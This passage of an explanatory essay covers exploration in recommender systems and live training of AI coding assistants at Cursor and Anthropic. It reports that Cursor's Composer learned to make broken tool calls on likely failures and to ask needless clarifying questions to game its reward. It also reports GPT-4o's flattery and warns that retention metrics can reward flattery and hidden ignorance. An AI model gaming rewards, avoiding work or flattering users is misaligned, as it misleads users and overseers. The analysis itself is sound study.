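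The outcry is also weak evidence of how many users objected, because only people who choose to speak are heard in such disputes. It may still have influenced firms. Meyer and colleagues warn that organizations that expect objections may abandon experiments or run them in secret.

### From experiments to exploration

Meyer and colleagues deliberately compared policies that people considered about equally appropriate, whereas exploration gives someone an option that looks worse. If people judge an experiment by its worst condition, they should accept exploration on a video feed, where the worst condition is a dull clip, and reject it in medicine, where it may be a failed treatment. If some people dislike experiments whatever the conditions are, a minority will object even on a video feed. Objections could also be stronger than in either set of studies if people learn that a platform knowingly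 gave them an option that looked worse to benefit others.

How a platform describes its exploration may matter as much as the exploration itself. Kim's label told people that the films were random and didn't mention an experiment. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the word "experiment" has strong negative associations, and they used it only in their descriptions of experiments. A firm could therefore provoke fewer objections by honestly telling users what they are getting and why, as long as it doesn't use friendlier words to hide a serious risk.

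People who disapprove of a practice may still keep using the service. The participants in these surveys rated imaginary decisions and lost nothing by objecting, while people who leave a real platform have to give something up. In the models of competition, a firm's freedom to explore depends on how many users leave after a poor result. That number can't be estimated from ratings of appropriateness or from a few minutes' use of an invented film site. A platform could measure it by labelling exploratory recommendations for one random group of users but not for another, then comparing how many people in each group were still active several months later.

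## Which algorithms recommendation platforms deploy, and why

The recommenders that companies describe publicly usually combine a greedy ranker with a small, capped amount of exploration. Few companies report letting an algorithm such as UCB or Thompson sampling control everything users see.

However, the published systems are a biased sample. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a bandit system they built at Microsoft and note that failures in such projects typically go unpublished. Researchers also have little reason to write about a recommender that never explores, so greedy systems mostly appear in print as the comparison group in an experiment. The published record therefore probably makes exploration look more common and more successful than it is.

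### Greedy ranking and the random share

Su and colleagues describe the ordinary recommender on Google's short-video service. It narrows billions of videos to hundreds of candidates, ranks them by predicted response, and arranges the page. Like most industrial recommenders, it learns from logs of how users responded to earlier recommendations, and engineers release an updated model at least once a day.

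Frequent retraining doesn't replace exploration, because the new logs contain results only for videos that the previous model chose. Without exploration, current users give up nothing, but creators lose when the ranker passes over their videos, and so do later users who would have enjoyed them. No rule limits this loss, and the platform can't easily measure it without data on the videos it didn't show.

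Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem at the websites that adopted their system, the Decision Service. The sites' existing recommenders didn't explore, so they couldn't evaluate articles they never picked. The Decision Service can add exploration by applying an epsilon-greedy rule to a default recommender. Randomly selected visitors then get recommendations that are worse on average, and the site limits the loss by setting the share of random choices. If the click rate for random articles is 2 percentage points lower than for default choices, choosing randomly 10% of the time lowers the overall click rate by 0.2 points.

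Besides discovering good articles, the site gets data it can reuse. For each visit t, the Decision Service records the context x_t, the choice a_t, the result r_t and the probability p_t of that choice. From N such records, engineers can estimate the average result of any other rule π:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,r_t}{p_t}.$$

The sum includes only visits on which π would have made the same choice as the site. Dividing by the probability of that choice makes up for choices that the site rarely made. If the site picks at random from ten articles on 10% of visits, every article has at least a 1% chance of being picked, and a click on an article with exactly that chance counts as 100 clicks. Agarwal and colleagues report that this method can compare a billion rules using about as much data as 21 A/B tests would need.

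Platforms may still use crude randomness partly because it lets them record useful probabilities for their choices. UCB usually has lower regret, but it always makes the same choice from the same data, so its records contain no useful probabilities.

### Reserved places and the threshold for leaving them

A platform can also reserve some places in its feed for exploration. Meta needed a separate system for this on Facebook Watch because, as Mahajan and colleagues explain, a well-optimized ranker usually demotes videos with uncertain predictions. Their system inserts exploratory videos into a user's session to keep the share of such videos at a preset level, about 6% in the test. Meta has deployed it in production.

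Within that share, the system uses a bandit algorithm. It looks for new creators similar to the ones a user already watches and removes any with low-quality videos. Thompson sampling then picks a creator for that user, based on how many of the creator's videos the user has engaged with and how many they have ignored. The algorithm therefore controls which new creators the user sees, but not how much the platform explores.

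The fixed share of exploratory videos also caps the loss of engagement. If these videos had got no engagement, total engagement would have fallen by about 6%, assuming that people watched everything else as before. In the test it fell by 0.53%, so exploratory videos got roughly 9% less engagement than the videos they replaced. This loss falls on the same viewers user exploration is meant to help.

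Google used its reserved places for item exploration and limited their number to cap the burden on each viewer. The system filled them with videos similar to those the user had watched before, and the ordinary ranker ordered those videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it had to compete with other videos without a reserved place.

That threshold limits how much help a successful video gets, but not how many people see a bad one. With a threshold of 100 positive responses, a video that pleases half its viewers needs about 200 showings, while one that pleases 5% needs about 2,000. The ranker should stop showing many poor videos before they reach the threshold, but a limit on showings would protect viewers more directly.

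More recent systems, such as those that Google and Alibaba described in 2025 and 2026, mostly try to choose better material for exploration.

### How Google put uncertainty into its ranker

The Thompson sampling ranker that Google tested required more changes to the recommender. The existing ranker is a neural network that predicts whether a user will watch a video to the end. Near its output, the network represents each user-video pair as 128 numbers, φ. It computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers and converts the score into a probability.

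Calculating the uncertainty of the whole network would be expensive, so Su and colleagues calculate it only for the final weights. They take the 128 numbers as given and estimate the variance of a score as

$$\sigma^2\,\phi^{\top}A^{-1}\phi, \qquad A = \epsilon I + \sum_s \phi_s\phi_s^{\top},$$

where the sum covers all past examples, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tiny constant that helps to keep the calculation stable. The matrix A records how much data the platform has on each kind of pairing, so the variance is high for kinds it has rarely seen.

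Suppose the summary had only two numbers, and the logs contained 10,000 examples of (1, 0) and 100 of (0, 1). If σ² is 10, the value Google used, the score's standard deviation is about 0.03 for the common kind and 0.32 for the rare kind. If the network predicts a 50% chance of completion for both, about two thirds of the random draws will fall between 49% and 51% for the common kind, and between 42% and 58% for the rare kind. When a platform chooses a few videos from hundreds, the highest draws will tend to come from the rare kind.

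The textbook algorithm updates the matrix A and inverts it after every result, which is too slow for a large service. Google's version adds each example to A during training but inverts A only at the end of each training run. The ranker uses that inverse to serve users until the next run. Su and colleagues compared two inversion methods and chose the less accurate one because it was much faster. They centre each random draw on the network's existing prediction, because calculating the centre exactly for yes-or-no outcomes would require going back over all past data.

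These shortcuts weaken the theoretical guarantees. The network keeps changing as it trains, so A combines summaries from different versions of it. Old examples also stay in A permanently, so the calculated uncertainty about a given summary can only fall, even if people's tastes change.

The burden of exploration falls on viewers who are shown videos whose appeal is uncertain, and this ranker has no fixed cap on how many of these videos they get. The number depends on σ², which the engineers set by hand so that the uncertainty roughly matched the disagreement among five separately trained models. Su and colleagues report live tests of this ranker but not a full launch. They also leave open how to explore when a ranker combines several predictions, as most rankers do.

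### Guardrails, short tests and delayed results

Companies document some of their reasons for limiting exploration. Su and colleagues treated user experience as a guardrail, meaning a measure that a new system must not noticeably worsen. A small fixed share of exploration presumably suits this rule because managers can estimate the largest likely loss in advance.

Short tests make the guardrail stricter. Suppose exploration immediately lowers engagement by 0.5%, and its benefits add back 0.1 percentage points each week, starting in the first. Engagement returns to normal in the fifth week, but later gains don't make up for the earlier losses until the end of the ninth. A four-week test would show an average loss of 0.25%, even if none of the benefits reached the comparison group. It is harder to establish from published papers whether managers reject exploration for this reason or because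 they fear losing users to competitors.

Optimal algorithms also solve a somewhat different problem from the one platforms face. In the standard theory, the options and their average rewards stay the same, so exploration should become rarer as the platform learns. A constant 6% share would be wasteful in that setting, but it makes more sense on a service that receives new videos every day. Tastes change too. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift readers' interests all at once on MSN, Microsoft's news site, so each day they restored the learning algorithm's responsiveness to new data.

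Results may also arrive late, since a click takes seconds to record but other outcomes can take days. Agarwal and colleagues warn that quick clicks on "clickbait" can temporarily bias a system towards such content. The Decision Service therefore waits the same length of time after every choice before it uses the result.

Delays are a particular problem for UCB. In the first section's example, the familiar option had 60 successes in 100 trials and the new one had 5 in 10. If the platform updates its scores only once every 10,000 users, UCB1 gives all 10,000 the new option, for an expected loss of 1,000 successes. Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw for each user and gives the new option to about a quarter of them, which reduces the expected loss to about 250.

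### Engineering, and the end of one commercial service

According to Agarwal and colleagues, each application of this kind needed substantial code and infrastructure, and most developers failed to implement it correctly. One common mistake is to record what a site finally displayed instead of what the algorithm chose. MSN's editors, for example, sometimes fix an important story in place. Suppose they show it to 1,000 readers and 300 click, but the log lists the algorithm's probability of picking the story as 1%. Each click then counts as 100, and the formula produces an estimate of 30 clicks per reader.

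Errors like this don't crash the site, so they are hard to find. Early in the MSN deployment, engineers traced the cause of a faulty model only after they had made the system fully reproducible and could replay exactly what it had done. Slivkins and colleagues list the need for engineering and internal support among the obstacles to exploration, citing the work on the Decision Service.

For several years, a firm could rent such a system instead of building one. Microsoft's Azure AI Personalizer took information about a user and a list of possible choices, and used reinforcement learning to pick one. According to its *Personalizer documentation*, Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023 and scheduled the service's retirement for 1 October 2026.

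The notice gives no reason. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* also reported that Microsoft had not explained the decision, and speculated that the company wanted to focus on areas with better long-term prospects. Microsoft also listed two other AI services, Anomaly Detector and Metrics Advisor, for retirement in 2026. Both look for unusual patterns in data and have nothing to do with exploration, so Personalizer's retirement is weak evidence that firms didn't want bandit algorithms. A reply on a Microsoft Learn forum suggested that customers move to Azure's general machine-learning platform, where they would probably have to do more of the engineering themselves.

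### Why the lowest average regret can be risky

Even a firm that could deploy an optimal algorithm might have reason not to. In bandit theory, "optimal" often means that average regret grows as slowly as Lai and Robbins's limit allows. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) showed that algorithms optimal in this sense have a small but significant chance of very large regret. If the assumptions behind these algorithms are wrong, even their average regret can grow much faster than the theory predicts.

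One such algorithm is KL-UCB, a version of UCB whose score is the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with an option's results. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 70%. If the better option fails its first few trials, its score drops below 0.7, and KL-UCB mostly shows the other one. The better option's score then rises slowly as more users arrive. After n failures in a row, and ignoring smaller terms, KL-UCB next tries it at about user number

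$$\left(\frac{1}{0.3}\right)^n.$$

Each additional failure therefore makes the wait about 3.3 times as long. After 12 failures, the next trial comes at about user 1.9 million, and by then the platform has lost about 190,000 successes.

If the results are independent, each additional failure has a probability of 0.2. A wait 3.3 times as long is one-fifth as likely, so very long waits add little to the average regret. The better option fails all of its first 12 trials in only about one in 244 million cases.

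But suppose the results come in runs, while the algorithm is designed for independent results and its other assumptions hold. The better option still succeeds 80% of the time overall, but only half the time after a failure. Each additional failure in a row then halves the probability of the run, but still makes the wait 3.3 times as long. Twelve failures at the start now happen about once in 10,000 cases, and the longest waits add the most to the average. Fan and Glynn's results imply that average regret grows at least about as fast as the number of users to the power 0.42, instead of logarithmically.

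For many continuous rewards, including normally distributed ones, the risk is larger even when all the assumptions are correct. Over a wide range of large losses x, the chance that regret exceeds x is roughly

$$P(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}.$$

A loss ten times as large is therefore only about ten times less likely. This is about as heavy as the tail can be while average regret stays logarithmic, because the sum of 1/x from 1 to T is roughly the logarithm of T. Average squared regret, which gives more weight to large losses, grows almost in proportion to the number of users.

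This always happens because the best option does badly in its early trials and then gets few chances to recover. Overrating a worse option is much less dangerous, because the platform keeps showing that option and its results correct the error.

Fan and Glynn also calculated what happens if a version of KL-UCB designed for normally distributed rewards assumes a variance of σ² when the true variance is σ₀². If the true variance is larger, average regret over T users grows at least roughly as fast as

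$$T^{\,1-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this is the square root of T, which for a million users is 1,000, compared with 14 for the logarithm, ignoring constants. If the true variance is only 10% larger, the power is about 0.09, and this would overtake the logarithm only with more users than any platform has. Slightly underestimating the variance therefore breaks the guarantee in theory but may not matter in practice.

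### Extra exploration as insurance

To reduce the risk of large regret, Fan and Glynn multiply the amount of exploration by 1 + b. If the model is correctly specified, the probability of regret above x then falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1 + b), while average regret grows by a factor of 1 + b.

In the example, setting b to 1 raises average regret over a million users from about 49 to 98 successes when results are independent, but the next trial after 12 failures comes at about user 1,400 instead of user 1.9 million. Each further failure multiplies the wait by only 1.8, so the longest waits no longer dominate the average, even when results come in runs.

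UCB1's large bonus, which looked wasteful in the first section, already protects it against an unlucky start. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus corresponds to setting b to 3 in a version of KL-UCB designed for the highest variance such rewards can have. By Fan and Glynn's formula, the probability that UCB1's regret exceeds x then falls at least as fast as 1/x⁴.

Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the analysis to cases where a firm knows little about how rewards are distributed, for example only that they lie between two limits. They proved that, for a version of UCB that is optimal in such cases, the chance that regret exceeds x falls at least about as fast as 1/x. They found the exact rate for rewards that can take only a few known values, such as one to five stars. For other rewards between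 two limits, the chance might fall faster, but the exact rate remains unknown. They left the fragility of Thompson sampling and the design of safer algorithms to future work. Their algorithm has to solve an optimization problem to score each option, which would be a serious obstacle for a ranker that scores hundreds of videos per request.

The crude method of giving a fixed share of visitors a random option also protects against a bad start, but it loses many more successes. If 10% of visitors get one of the two options at random, at least 5% get each option, so the better one seldom goes more than a few dozen users without being shown. But at least 5% also always get the worse one, which loses about 5,000 successes per million users, compared with 98 for KL-UCB with doubled exploration. Su and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues give other reasons for their designs, so any protection from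 a fixed share of exploration is probably a side effect.

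## How AI assistants learn from their users at work

A recommender chooses among existing items, but an AI assistant writes a new answer each time, so its options are all the answers it could give. A firm learns which answers users want by showing them some. Cursor, a code editor, has trained its models on live use. Anthropic tested a change to Claude Code, its assistant for writing and changing software, on users without telling them.

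### Learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. Its model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains the model on the suggestions people accept and reject.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

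$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The model varies its outputs at random, and training makes those with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Let π_θ(a|s) be the probability that a model with weights θ produces output a in situation s, and R(s,a) the reward. The average reward J then changes with the weights according to

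$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The average is over the current model's outputs, so results from an earlier version no longer give the right value. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to get data for the next update, and one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The model explores by randomly varying what it shows. When it is unsure about a suggestion, it shows it only some of the time, and it learns whether programmers want the suggestion only from those times. If the variation disappears too soon, the model can get stuck, much as a greedy algorithm does. Suppose programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, so that showing it gives an average reward of 0.15. If the model shows it with probability π, each request raises the log-odds of showing it by an average amount proportional to 0.15 × π(1 − π).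 The model learns about 25 times more slowly when π is 1% than when π is 50%, and it doesn't learn at all when π is zero.

An unwelcome suggestion briefly distracts the programmer. Regular users see suggestions throughout the day, so they also get much of the benefit of earlier trials.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected at least a fifth fewer. The gain therefore came mostly from withholding unwelcome suggestions, which a simple filter might also have done to some extent.

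### A new version every five hours

Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but not the programmer. Training on live use avoids the need for a simulated user. Each round has five steps:

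1. Cursor serves the current version and collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through offline tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In an A/B test of the improved Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. The test measures the benefit of the training, not any harm to the users whose sessions supplied the data.

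Cursor expects each new version to be better than the last, so releasing it isn't exploration in the strict sense. But users are the first to find out whether it is better. Cursor's offline tests protect them from versions that are clearly worse, but less so from faults that appear only when a real person is involved. Cursor trains on live use because of that gap.

Small losses could also accumulate. If each version were 0.2% worse than the one before in some respect, the tests might miss each decline. But after twenty releases, in just over four days, the model would be about 4% worse. Comparing new versions with one from several weeks earlier would help detect this.

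### Two faults in the reward

Live training also went wrong in ways that the offline tests didn't prevent. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earned 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt would earn −0.4 on average, but a broken call would count as 0 because Cursor threw the example away. Training would favour the broken call, although the user would prefer the attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

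The second fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit them. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed the problem and changed the reward.

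In both cases, users got worse service because the model was exploiting a faulty measure, not because Cursor wanted to learn about an uncertain option. Exploration still contributed, because training finds such loopholes through random variation.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating just produces a higher score in a simulation but is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done. The clarifying questions support this only partly, because Cursor discovered them by monitoring, and a polite question gives users less cause for complaint than broken code does.

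Cursor also runs A/B tests on the software around its models, such as their instructions and tools. Heule and Katz describe two measures of quality in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the assistant's code that remains in the user's files after a set time. For the other, a language model checks the user's replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. Both measures can miss a mistake that the user hasn't noticed, since faulty code may stay in place for months.

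Live data may now benefit people well beyond the programmers who supply it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the product Grok Build (Ehsan, 2026). Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained a later model, Grok 4.5, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which include users' interactions with code and tools.

### An unannounced test of shorter plans

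In Claude Code's plan mode, the assistant describes what it plans to do, and the user approves or rejects the plan before any code changes. In March 2026, a developer noticed that these plans had shrunk to brief lists. In *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow*, ramoz (2026) complained that Anthropic was experimenting on a paid professional tool without telling its users.

The test compared the existing version with three others, called "trim", "cut" and "cap", which set increasingly strict limits on the length of plans. The strictest, which ramoz had received, allowed at most 40 lines and no section on context. *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* adds that this version also banned prose paragraphs, and that users could not opt out.

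A Claude Code engineer replied in the public discussion. The test covered thousands of users. Its hypothesis was that with shorter plans, fewer users would hit their rate limits, the caps on how much they can use the service, and the work would turn out about as well. According to ramoz, the engineer ended the test because early results showed little effect on rate limits.

According to a comment in the unofficial *source dump of claude code*, the main measure was the average cost of a session, because the text a model writes costs five times as much as the text it reads. Lower costs would have helped Anthropic as well as users close to their limits. The engineers also watched for signs of harm, including more negative feedback, more tool errors, and more requests per session in case thin plans led to more rework.

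These safeguards don't directly measure whether a user can still spot a mistake in the plan. According to the same comment, users rejected 20% of the shortest plans and 50% of the longest. This may be because people prefer short plans, but difficult tasks probably need longer ones and go wrong more often. Users may also approve a short plan because it leaves out details that a careful reader would have questioned.

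Commenters on the forum Hacker News disagreed about the test, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. Critics wanted a professional tool to behave predictably. One compared the test to Photoshop silently changing black to dark grey in a finished file, which is more serious than moving a button. Others replied that firms routinely test their products this way, that a language model's output varies anyway, and that professionals should check it. One commenter accepted A/B tests in general but objected to making the assistant much less effective as part of one. As with the outcry over Facebook's experiment, the comments can't show how many affected users minded.

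This was an ordinary product test. Engineers wrote the variants in advance, assigned users to them and decided when to stop. A bandit algorithm would have moved users towards the better variants as results arrived. But that might not have helped ramoz. If the algorithm had been set to reduce session costs, and shorter plans had been cheaper, it would have sent more users to the strictest variant.

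The test does resemble bandit exploration in that some users may get worse plans so that the firm can decide what everyone gets later. Shorter plans might have been an improvement for someone who often hits a limit, but they looked worse from the start for someone who relies on reading the plan. The result had some value to later users because it gave Anthropic a reason not to shorten everyone's plans.

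### What the terms allow

Anthropic's subscription terms, as quoted by a commenter on frontpage, let the company change content, features and services from time to time and don't guarantee that any particular feature will remain available. The quoted clause doesn't mention experiments, promise notice or offer an opt-out. The commenter interpreted it as allowing the company to give different versions to different groups of users.

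The terms also forbid users from decompiling or reverse-engineering the service, except where the law overrides the ban. Commenters disagreed about whether this should apply to a program on the user's own computer, although the quoted definition of the service includes apps and software. Subscribers who inspect the program to find out whether they are in a test may therefore be breaking the terms.

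Anthropic was more open about at least one other test. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, announced that the company would test a higher default "effort" level for business customers. Higher effort makes the model reason for longer, which improves its answers but takes more time and tokens. Customers could change the default in their settings.

An optional setting helps only the users who change it. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic added notices to make the setting clearer. Most users still kept the medium default, and the company restored the higher one on 7 April.

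Users can also be harmed when a company avoids live tests. On 16 April, Anthropic told its models to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. If it had first tried the instruction on a small random group of users and measured the quality of their work, fewer people might have been affected. Anthropic has since promised more gradual rollouts and "soak periods" to watch for problems when a change might make the assistant less intelligent.

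Overlapping experiments can also make bugs harder to diagnose. In March 2026, a bug made Claude Code lose track of its earlier reasoning. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find the cause.

### When the user is at work

An assistant's work may take much longer to judge than a dull clip, which a viewer can skip within seconds. Composer's users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow to several hours as assistants take on longer tasks. Cursor's later model Grok 4.7 was trained for such work on tasks that last several hours.

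AI assistants get fewer trials to learn from when tasks are longer. Telling apart two options whose success rates differ by 0.1 takes about 100 trials of each. Those 200 trials take a little over an hour of viewing with 20-second videos, but 800 hours of work with four-hour tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback on longer tasks to be clearer, because the user judges a finished result. But a single judgment on a long series of steps doesn't show which steps caused a failure.

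Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, propose a method that doesn't need numerical rewards. A model reads records of its past attempts and writes down general lessons. Training then teaches it to act as it would if those lessons were in its prompt. This avoids the kind of faulty reward that led Composer to break its tool calls. But the researchers tested the method only on two text-based puzzle games, where the game accurately reports whether a move worked. A programmer's reply is less reliable evidence of success, and a failed attempt at work, unlike one in a game, can harm the user.

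Failures at work also do more harm than bad recommendations on a video service. Suppose an experimental version of an assistant fails on 2 more tasks in every 100, and each failure takes an hour to repair. Over 1,000 tasks, users lose 20 hours. If a video service showed 20 more bad clips of 20 seconds each, viewers would lose less than seven minutes. Faulty software can also harm the programmer's customers, who never chose the assistant.

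Users who pay have a stronger claim to good service, especially if they pay $200 a month, the price of Claude Code's most expensive individual plan. Their subscriptions also give firms a way to compensate them. After the problems of March and April, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers. A firm could likewise give people in a risky test a larger usage allowance, like the payments for exploration discussed earlier. The allowance would have to be worth more than the time they lost.

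Dissatisfied programmers can also switch products. One commenter on frontpage had moved from Claude Code to a competitor, OpenCode. Ehsan reports that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's model they used. Cursor lets people change models in the middle of a conversation, although Heule and Katz warn that the first reply will be slower and more expensive, and that summarizing the conversation to reduce the delay and expense can lose important details. In *Cursor adoption loss through workflow disruption*, Ou (2026) reports having been happy with Cursor for a long time, partly because it felt like an extension of an editor Ou had used for nearly a decade. Habit can therefore keep people with a product, but the product loses that advantage when a change disrupts how they work.

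In the models of competition, easy switching discourages exploration that users notice. Cursor's random variations in suggestions are small enough that few people would leave over any one, but more might leave over a version that ruined an afternoon's work. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to limit live exploration to minor choices and to try riskier changes on their own staff first, though staff may not use the product as customers do.

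### When tests reward keeping the user

Even without exploration, a firm may fail to serve its current users because the measure it tries to improve may not reflect their interests well. If a firm releases only updates that raise retention (the share of users who keep coming back), some of those updates will make the assistant more helpful. Others may make it flatter users, prolong conversations with unnecessary follow-up questions, or hide its ignorance so that people don't try a competitor, even if the firm intends none of this.

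An episode at OpenAI makes the concern plausible. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT agree with users excessively. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests had seemed to show that people who tried the new version liked it. Users' immediate approval didn't show that the assistant was giving them worse advice. The tests failed to stop the flattery, but this doesn't prove that selection for retention caused it, because OpenAI had already trained the update before running them.

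A/B tests alone probably shape a model only weakly. Each test ends in a decision to release an update or not, which conveys at most one bit of information, while training can adjust a model's weights using many thousands of reactions. Live training of the kind Cursor used could therefore push a model much further towards whatever the training rewards. Code that stays in use is a better sign of success than a user who returns, but a fall in dissatisfied messages is more ambiguous, because the assistant could be making fewer mistakes or sounding more confident about the ones it makes.
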